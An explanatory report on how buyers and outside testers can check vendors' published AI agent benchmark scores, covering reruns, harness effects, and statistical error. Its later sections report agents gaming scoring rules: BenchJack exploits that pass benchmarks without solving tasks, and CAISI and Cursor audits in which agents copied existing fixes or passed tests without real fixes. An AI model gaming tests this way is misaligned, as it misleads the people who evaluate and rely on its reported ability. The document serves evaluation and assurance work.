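# Independent assurance of vendor-reported AI agent performance claims

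## What is a performance claim about an AI agent, and what counts as independent assurance?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers or operate a computer through its screen. A vendor is a company that makes or sells an agent or the model inside it, and a performance claim is a figure the vendor publishes for how well the agent works, such as a test score or the share of customer enquiries it closed without human help. Independent assurance means that somebody outside the vendor's control has checked the claim and reported the result. A verifier is any outside body that does this, by whatever method.

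Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, which makes products harder to compare and results harder to reproduce. Two vendors can both advertise an agent even if one product works alone for hours and the other needs a person's approval at every step.

### What a single percentage omits

Take an invented claim of a familiar sort: "Our agent resolves 80% of tasks." The arithmetic behind it is simple. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the success rate over N tasks as

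$$\text{SuccessRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the agent's work on task $i$ passes the check and 0 if it fails. Nearly everything that goes into this sum is the vendor's choice.

The vendor picks the tasks and may exclude some afterwards. If an agent succeeded on 720 of 1,000 tasks and the vendor then dropped 100 of the failures as "out of scope", the success rate would rise from 72% to 80% with no change in the agent. The rate depends as much on the scoring rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates an agent's closing message from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

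A performance claim also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Agents behave differently from run to run, so engineers use two measures, pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time but succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If the invented agent has an 80% chance of success on every task at every attempt, its pass@3 is 99.2% and its pass^3 is 51.2%. If it instead always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures are 80%. The headline figure is the same in both cases, so a buyer who needs consistency would want to know which kind of agent the vendor is selling.

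The claim also omits the limit on the time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the agent could use on each task. It omits the model version too, which can matter even when the model is the same. R&D World (2026) listed scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two products with identical model weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3, because Fable's safety filter sometimes interrupts a task and hands it to an older model. A score without the filters describes a product that the public cannot use, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, and Anthropic can retune the filtered product at any time. Anthropic still sold its model in two such forms in November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

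The last element is the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it prompts, tools and limits. Any test of an agent measures the model and harness together, so changing the harness can change the score.

A vendor can state all of this if it wants to. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web page that summarises results on an earlier version of the same test, reports a score of 82% for Claude Mythos Preview on 89 tasks. It specifies five attempts at each task (445 trials in total), a budget of one million tokens per task, a named harness and the test's standard time limits. It also reports OpenAI's score of 75.1% for GPT-5.4, but notes that OpenAI used a specialised harness and that the two scores are not directly comparable.

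### Why agents are harder to check than models that answer questions

Performance claims are harder to verify for an agent than for a model that only answers questions. To test a question-answering model, the verifier needs the questions, an answer key and access to the model. An agent acts over many turns and changes its environment, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. To repeat the test, the verifier has to recreate that environment. In OSWorld, a test of general computer use, scripts inspect files, application settings and database contents after the agent has finished. Tests of customer-service agents often need a second model to play the customer, which adds another source of variation.

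An agent can also complete a task in more than one way. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. For reasons like this, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) compares evaluating an agent to auditing a workflow. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, put agent evaluations outside the scope of its best-practice document. It notes that many of the practices apply to agents, but that reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the test environment raise further methodological problems.

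### Three sources for the same number

How a verifier can check the 80% depends on where it came from. It may be a score on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents real problem reports from open-source Python projects and counts a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Outsiders can obtain the tasks and the rule, so in principle they can repeat the measurement.

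The vendor may also have built the benchmark itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has an internal suite called CursorBench. Its tasks are ambiguous, span several files and come from real sessions in the editor, and they are arguably closer to a programmer's daily work than most public tests. But anyone who doubts the results would have to ask Cursor for the tasks, and Cursor also uses the suite to score its own model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports those scores beside measurements from an outside tester, Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI republishes CursorBench results from Cursor's public leaderboard on its own site, which is easy to mistake for an independent check.

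Finally, the figure may come from live use, where it depends heavily on the counting rules. For example, the software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its customer-service agent, Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more. The conversation therefore counts as resolved even if the customer leaves out of frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. A 2026 post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, points out that this correction misses a customer who emails three days later or telephones.

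In mid-2026 Intercom changed the denominator as well, and stopped counting conversations in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer. Fin's notice of the change gives an example of 1,000 conversations, of which Fin was active in 750, could answer in 500 and resolved 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 33% (250/750) to 50% (250/500), while the share of all conversations resolved stays at 25%. Intercom announced the change openly and there is a reasonable case for it, but it makes figures from different dates hard to compare. Intercom gave Fin's average resolution rate as 67% in March 2026; Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* gives 76% and does not state which denominator it uses.

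That guide is sales material but still useful. It distinguishes resolution from deflection (enquiries that never reach a human, including those of people who read a help page and gave up) and from containment (conversations that end without a handover to a human). It warns that a vendor with 90% deflection may have a true resolution rate of 40%. It adds that most vendors use their own AI to grade their own AI's conversations, an obvious conflict of interest when they charge for each conversation marked "resolved", as Fin also does.

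### Three questions about any claim

Suppose the buyer learns that the hypothetical 80% is a score on a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. The buyer then has three separate questions: whether the vendor reported the score truthfully, whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether the result carries over to the buyer's own work. A favorable answer to one is not evidence about the others.

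Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) sets out a method for checking a vendor's measurements and whether they carry over to what the vendor claims. The reader establishes what exactly the vendor claims, then what it tested, and then whether the two match. The brief is based on *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which borrows from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. The paper divides the objects of claims into criteria, which can be measured directly, and constructs, which are abstract. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested. The paper's example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that the system can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook requires little more evidence, but inferring that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert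 requires much more, because such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, about which Olympiad problems reveal little.

The first step in applying the method to the invented claim is to reword it. "The agent passed 80% of the tasks in this benchmark, under these conditions" is about a criterion, and the score supports it directly. "Resolves 80% of tasks", with no tasks specified, is closer to a claim about a construct, something like competence at customer service. It would need evidence that the tasks cover the job (content validity), that the score reflects the skill and nothing else (construct validity), and that the score holds in other settings (external validity). Salaudeen and colleagues also list criterion validity, which is agreement with a measure that people already trust, but this can be hard to obtain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic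 General-Purpose AI* (2026) used the framework to grade evidence about agents and left out criterion validity because no gold-standard measures existed for the traits in question. A buyer of a customer-service agent is arguably better placed to obtain it, with years of records of how human staff dealt with the same enquiries.

The framework mostly assumes that the score is accurate, so it offers little protection against a vendor who misreports. Truthful reporting therefore needs a separate question. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, makes a similar distinction. It reserves "verification" for confirming the truth of results already obtained, and "validation" for confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended future use.

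Whether a performance result carries over to a customer's deployment depends on the customer as much as the vendor. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a provider's evidence of general capability does not show whether the customer's workflow preserves the test conditions, and that the customer should justify the local use. It also warns against averaging strong and weak evidence into one score. Fin reports a 76% average, but 58% at Anthropic and 65–72% at the retail software company Lightspeed. These figures may all be true, because an average can be far from a particular customer's result.

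### Who counts as independent

An ISO/IEC standard classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A first party is the provider, and the standard also puts designers, owners, investors and advertisers in this group. A consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work. A second party has a user's interest, such as a bank that tries the agent on last year's customer enquiries, a consumer organisation, or a regulator that protects consumers. A third party is a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

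"Independence" in this vocabulary means freedom from another's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment. Impartiality is a separate term that means objectivity about the outcome, and it can be understood as freedom from conflicts of interest. So a firm paid by the vendor can qualify as a third party and still have a reason to please the vendor. Accreditation, in which a higher body recognises a verifier as competent and impartial, exists partly to address this conflict of interest.

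### What each form of check can establish

The most direct check is for an outside party to rerun the same benchmark on the same agent and see whether the score recurs. This helps show whether the vendor reported the score truthfully, provided the vendor has disclosed the conditions listed above. Some difference between runs is normal. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing each of 89 tasks, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so a rerun at 76% would not refute a reported 80%. A rerun also reproduces any fault in the scoring rule. It cannot check a live resolution rate, because the original conversations cannot be repeated.

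A verifier can instead read the trajectories. A trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the step-by-step record of what an agent did on one task. Reading it can expose reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the intended task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to help with the volume. The review can also find good work that the scoring rule rejected. For the invented claim, it would show whether the 80% were real successes. It could not show that the vendor had handed over every trajectory, or that the agent in the records is the one on sale. It also would not reliably reveal contamination, which occurs when tasks or answers are in the model's training data or within its reach during the test. The records would show an agent looking up an answer,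 but an agent that memorised it in training may simply appear to be quick.

A hidden test set is the better tool against contamination. It consists of benchmark tasks that the verifier keeps from vendors so that vendors cannot tune their agents to them. If the hypothetical agent scores about 80% on unseen tasks of equal difficulty, memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the original score. A score of 60% is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been tuned to the public tasks or the hidden ones may be more difficult, and outsiders cannot inspect the hidden tasks to find out. Hidden tasks can also be as unlike the buyer's work as public ones.

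ISO describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate supports the 80% claim only if the standard sets a success rate and a way of measuring it. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not support it, because that standard covers how an organisation governs its AI, and a well-governed company may still sell an agent that fails half its tasks. Buyers will also encounter AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents.

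In attestation, a professional accountant gives a formal opinion on a claim, measured against stated criteria. ISO uses the word more broadly, for issuing any statement of conformity, and cautions that such a statement does not in itself carry a legal guarantee, a caution reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. Accountants already issue SOC 2 reports on the controls of companies that handle other firms' data, and Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that work on AI will resemble these reports. One accountant interviewed in the article thinks developers are more likely to have engagements on whether a system functions, while businesses that use AI are more likely to have engagements on governance. There is no comprehensive framework of criteria yet. Another interviewee describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination, in which the vendor helps determine the criteria by working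 out its risks and what it wants to guard against.

Attestation is probably the best of these methods for a figure from live use, because an accountant can recount logged conversations against a written definition. The opinion would still depend on that definition, so under Intercom's rules an accountant could correctly confirm a resolution rate that includes customers who gave up and left.

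## Do vendors' scores hold up when someone else runs the test?

Vendors' scores mostly hold up when the outsider runs the test the way the vendor did. Published reruns tend to land within a few percentage points of the vendor's figure when the tester uses the vendor's own harness, but can come out 20 points lower with a different one. Outright failures to reproduce a score are rare, but few reruns are done. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 223 models on the science test GPQA, with 221 self-reported results and no verified ones. Those counts cover only the site's own entries and understate outside testing, since Epoch AI, for one, runs GPQA itself.

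### Epoch AI's comparison of eight models

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on the GPQA benchmark with scores from its own runs. Epoch uses GPQA Diamond, a version with 198 multiple-choice science questions that have four options each. It chose the best performer it had tested from each of eight developers and took the published scores from the developers' papers, blog posts or documentation. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

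| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
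| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Epoch's z-test divides the gap between the two scores by it. For GPT-5:

$$z = \frac{85.7 - 84.5}{2.2} = 0.55$$

If OpenAI's figure came from the same distribution as Epoch's, a gap at least this large would occur about 59% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when that probability is below 5%, which requires a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. No model's z-score was close to either threshold. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

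However, the test could only have caught fairly large exaggerations. It would have flagged GPT-5 only if OpenAI had reported more than 88.8%, a gap of 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.2). For Claude Opus 4.1, the gap would have had to exceed 6.3 points. A vendor that added three points to a true score would have passed in all eight cases.

The standard error also doesn't quite fit this comparison. Epoch calculates it with the method from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. Chance error then comes from both the choice of questions and the variation in the model's answers to the same question between runs. OpenAI and Epoch used the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions affected both scores equally and cancels out of the gap, but the standard error still includes it. Miller recommends comparing models question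 by question for this reason, but that requires the vendor's result on every question. Epoch's test also has an error in the other direction, because it treats the vendor's figure as free of chance error, which makes a gap look more significant than it is.

A rough calculation can correct for both. A single run at 84.5% on 198 questions has a total standard error of 2.6 points. Averaging several runs reduces only the run-to-run component. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA. If it did so for GPT-5, the drop in standard error from 2.6 to 2.2 points implies a run-to-run error of about 1.4 points for one run and 0.35 for the average of 16. The gap of 1.2 points is unremarkable if OpenAI ran the test once. If OpenAI also averaged 16 runs, the gap is about two and a half standard errors and probably reflects a real difference, such as another prompt.

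Six of the eight reported figures are above Epoch's, or six of seven without Mistral, whose figure was not its own. If each figure were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would be above it about 6% of the time. The seven average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. This is weak evidence of a small upward tilt, which need not involve dishonesty. Vendors know which settings suit their models, whereas Epoch uses each model's default temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and adds no system prompt. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, although it could not rule out chance as the reason.

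Taking one model per developer also left out a large discrepancy. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. That gap would easily have failed Epoch's z-test. Epoch attributes it to different settings but could not identify which ones, because benchmark administrators often do not report the prompt and temperature they used.

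All of this concerns a question-answering test, which is close to the easiest case for a rerun.

### How much two runs of an agent differ by chance

The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4.2 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.8 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. But a rerun uses the same tasks, so its score should vary less. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. It averages 80%, but only its results on that last 20% can change between runs. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.25 / n}$, which is 2.4 points on 89 tasks and 1.0 on 500. If the vendor and the verifier each ran the test once, both scores have this error, so the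 gap between them would have to exceed about 6.6 points on 89 tasks, or 2.8 on 500, to be significant at the 5% level.

Results from real agents roughly match this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% in one harness with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half the formula's figure. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in another harness, almost exactly what the formula gives. The formula is therefore a sensible upper limit when nobody has measured the actual variation. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the randomness, although in theory it should.

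The same data indicate how much a vendor could gain by publishing only its best run. The best of the ten Devstral 2 runs scored 65.0%, 1.5 points above the average, and the best Qwen3-32B run was 2.9 points above its average. The published score would be a real measurement, and a single rerun would probably not reveal that the vendor had selected it.

Run-to-run error is the right measure for judging whether a score will recur, but not whether one agent is better than another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that most people care about the underlying ability, so the error should also include variation from the choice of tasks. He criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for measuring only the variation between runs. A rerun within a point of the vendor's 80% is good evidence that the measurement repeats, but much weaker evidence that the agent would score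 80% on another 89 tasks of the same kind.

### Everything else that moves the score

The harness usually affects scores more than chance does. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect was sometimes larger in 2025. Brand and Denain (2025) reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using a harness called Agentless. Some models often failed to call the tools that Epoch's harness offered, and they failed the task whenever this happened.

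Much of the harness effect on Terminal-Bench comes from speed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's plain one. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI, but most of the gap disappeared when they extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original. The model could solve most of the same tasks in either harness, but it often ran out of time in Terminus 2. Across all the agents, more than half of the failed attempts at the standard limit were timeouts. A fast harness therefore raises a vendor's score, but that advantage matters only to buyers who care about speed. The newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents enough time, memory and processing power that these limits should no longer affect the result.

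A score also depends on how the tester connects to the model. Outside testers normally use an API, the interface by which one program calls another. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard format. For models with downloadable weights, testers can also choose among many hosting companies. When Epoch AI tested the same open models through different hosts, it found rejected requests, empty or truncated answers, and one host that ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort regardless of what the tester requested. Such problems were more common with newer models, for which buyers most want independent scores. These faults nearly always lower a score, so a hasty rerun is likely to make an honest vendor seem to have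 exaggerated.

Vendors have also left tasks out. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch itself uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. An agent that scores 80% on 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing 23. The actual effect is probably far smaller. Epoch calculated that removing the 16 tasks it omits would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

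The verifier's set-up can also be at fault. Epoch overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who had compared a vendor's figure with Epoch's in January would have seen a larger gap, part of which came from Epoch's set-up. The benchmark may change too. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including tests that rejected correct solutions, and released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored 58.0% on the original version and 70.1% on the repaired one. The ranking of 19 agents barely changed, so a buyer can trust the order more than the percentages, at least when the agents' scores are not close.

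### Reruns of recent agents

The best recent comparison on an agent benchmark comes from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro as a harder alternative to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS reran three OpenAI models in both the Codex and Terminus 2 harnesses, and two Anthropic models in Terminus 2 alone. For SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-bench Verified* by the testing company Vals AI reports scores from running nearly every model in the same minimal harness, and Steel.dev collects the vendors' own figures. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 can be compared with the reruns that Snorkel AI lists.

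| Benchmark | Model | Vendor's figure (%) | Rerun in vendor's harness (%) | Rerun in a common harness (%) | Rerun figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 | CAIS |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 | CAIS |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 | CAIS |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | – | 56.7 | CAIS |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | – | 51.4 | CAIS |
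| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 55.1 | Snorkel AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | – | 78.8 | Vals AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | – | 77.4 | Vals AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | – | 75.8 | Vals AI |

In the vendor's harness, the four reruns differ from OpenAI's figures by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and one rerun scored higher. It is hard to say whether the gaps of 3.0 and 3.7 points on SWE-bench Pro are more than chance. Under the standard formula, two single runs on 731 tasks could easily differ by 5 points. If the run-to-run error is only half of what the formula gives, as it was for Devstral 2, a gap above about 2.5 points is significant. CAIS also stopped agents from looking up the original fixes in the project's history or on GitHub, which could explain part of the gap if OpenAI's environment allowed such lookups.

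Eight of the nine vendor figures are higher than the rerun in a common harness, by 0.2 to 20 points. The large gaps are all for OpenAI models that scored much higher in OpenAI's Codex. But a model sometimes scores lower in its vendor's own harness. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal harness and 76.4% in Codex. On version 2.1 of its benchmark, the Terminal-Bench team measured Gemini 3 Pro at 74.4% in Terminus 2 and 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI.

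The harness seems to matter less on Terminal-Bench for some newer models. In the team's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a gap of about 5 points, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. R&D World listed a published score of 84.3 for Fable 5, which is about a point above the team's Claude Code result and within the stated margin of 2.0.

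Independent testers can disagree with each other as much as with the vendor. Scale AI keeps its own SWE-bench Pro leaderboard with a common harness, and Morph, which sells coding tools, copied the scores in September 2026. Scale scored GPT-5.4 at 59.1%, higher than OpenAI's 57.7% and either of CAIS's results. It scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.9% and CAIS scored it at 56.7%, with Anthropic's 53.4% in between. A buyer who treated any one rerun as the true score would judge the same vendor honest or dishonest depending on the tester.

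Another reason for caution about the close matches is that testers sometimes use the vendor's score to check their own set-up. CAIS did this when it reran GPT-5.4 in Codex and compared the result with OpenAI's published figure. Epoch similarly describes testers of open models experimenting at length to replicate known scores before they trust a third-party host. This is sensible, since a low score usually means that something is broken. But a tester who looks for faults until the result resembles the vendor's, and then stops, will find agreement more often than one who fixed the procedure in advance. None of the comparisons above had a published plan, fixed in advance, that would rule this out.

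The clearest failure to reproduce a score comes from academic work on open models. The developers of OpenSWE-32B, a model with downloadable weights, reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports 44.0% on a subset of 100 tasks, using the same temperature, context window and 300-step limit, in a harness configuration that OpenSWE's developers supplied. The standard error for that subset is nearly 5 points, so chance could explain some of the 18-point gap but, if the subset was representative, probably not all of it. The researchers flagged the figure and left OpenSWE out of their main table. They could run this comparison only because the weights were public and the developers answered their questions.

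Independent reruns are scarcest for the newest models, where buyers need them most. When Morph copied Scale's leaderboard, it had no standardised scores on the public tasks for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, so buyers had only the vendors' figures or none. Scale Labs has tested newer models on a second version of the benchmark, but Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on it. Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores had reached the ceiling. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark because of contamination. When every strong agent scores close to 100%, reruns will almost always agree with vendors' scores, so the agreement provides little assurance.

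### When the tested model was not the released one

A score can also be accurate but describe a system the public never receives. The two best-known cases are from 2024 and 2025, and neither involved an agent benchmark. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model took ARC-AGI-1, a grid-puzzle test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the test's successor, reports that the preview scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task and 88% at about $20,000 per task. The puzzles came from a set held back for verifying closed models, so this was stronger evidence than a vendor's own run on public tasks. The publicly released o3, at medium reasoning effort, scored 53% on the same set. It was a different model and used much less computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change, but customers could not buy the preview or run the released model with the preview's computing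 budget.

The same problem arose in April 2025 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta announced a rank near the top, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the model it released for download. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules. The released model then entered the leaderboard about thirty places lower. Rerunning the votes on the experimental version would have confirmed Meta's rank, so only a test of the released model could show that customers were getting something else.

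## Can a score be reproduced and still mislead?

A reproduced score can still mislead. A rerun that follows the vendor's procedure uses the same tasks, scoring rule and model, so a fault in any of them affects both scores equally. Suppose an agent properly solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and a gap in the scoring rule lets it pass another 20 without doing the work. The vendor reports 80%, and an honest verifier also measures about 80%, although the agent solves only 60% of the tasks. Besides gaps in scoring rules, researchers have documented contaminated or badly written tasks, tests that accept work users would reject, and averages that hide inconsistent performance.

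### Scoring rules that agents can pass without doing the task

Some scoring rules accept wrong answers. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a test of web browsing. An agent had to calculate how long a route would take and answered "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports problems in the task setup or scoring of many agent benchmarks.

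Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, measured how high an agent could score by deliberately exploiting such gaps. They sorted the causes of past incidents into eight classes, including poor separation between the agent and the software that grades it. They then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The coding agent maps how the benchmark produces its scores, searches for flaws, then builds an exploit and runs it to see what score it gets. To keep the test fair, the exploit had to use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run.

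Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, with about 8,600 tasks in total. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, the exploit passed fewer than 90%. They found 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score.

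These results show how exposed the benchmarks are, but not how much any published score is inflated. The share of exposed tasks also depends on which flaws one counts. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) found that 16% of 1,968 tasks in five command-line benchmarks were hackable. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, confirmed 14 hackable tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while BenchJack could pass nearly all 89. The counts differ because Bercovich and colleagues looked for weaknesses in each task's own tests, whereas BenchJack found a flaw in the design the tasks share. Bercovich and colleagues also told the models to look for a way around the tests, which an ordinary evaluation does not do.

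The best evidence of how often agents cheat without such encouragement comes from CAISI, which searched the logs of its own past evaluations and described the search in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Three AI models read each transcript, along with the intended solution and a list of known cheating methods, and each rated its confidence that the agent had cheated on a scale of 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection if the average rating was at least 5, and people then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

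| Benchmark | How agents got the unintended pass | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Caused the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

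The figures in the table come from CAISI's overview and are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages across models that behaved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini accounted for all five cases of passing the tests without a real fix (1% of its 498 tasks), while GPT-5 had none. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right.

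On most benchmarks, then, cheating by 2025 models would have changed a score by less than the normal variation between runs. The problem looks worse for a newer model on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which built an agent to read trajectories. The agent classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts as retrieving the existing fix rather than working it out. According to gmagazine, the agent read 731 trajectories and was not told which had passed, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access. Cursor sells a competing model, so it has a reason to publicise this, although Jain reports that other models' scores fell too.

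Counting the answers an agent copied overstates how much copying inflated its score. In Cursor's audit, striking out every fix that Opus retrieved would lower its score by about 55 points, to 32%. When retrieval was blocked, the score fell by only 14 points, because Opus could solve most of those tasks without it. moogician, a blog by one of BenchJack's developers, reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder copied the answer from the project's history in 24.4% of its trajectories, but that its corrected SWE-bench score was 76.2%, compared with the 81.4% its developers had claimed. Rerunning the benchmark with the loophole closed is a better way to measure inflation, though restricting internet access may also remove some legitimate help.

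### Cheating by submitters and reward hacking by models

In all these cases the model took the shortcut, but on a public leaderboard the people who submit an agent can also cheat. The Terminal-Bench team calls it reward hacking when a model exploits a loophole, and cheating when a submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks.

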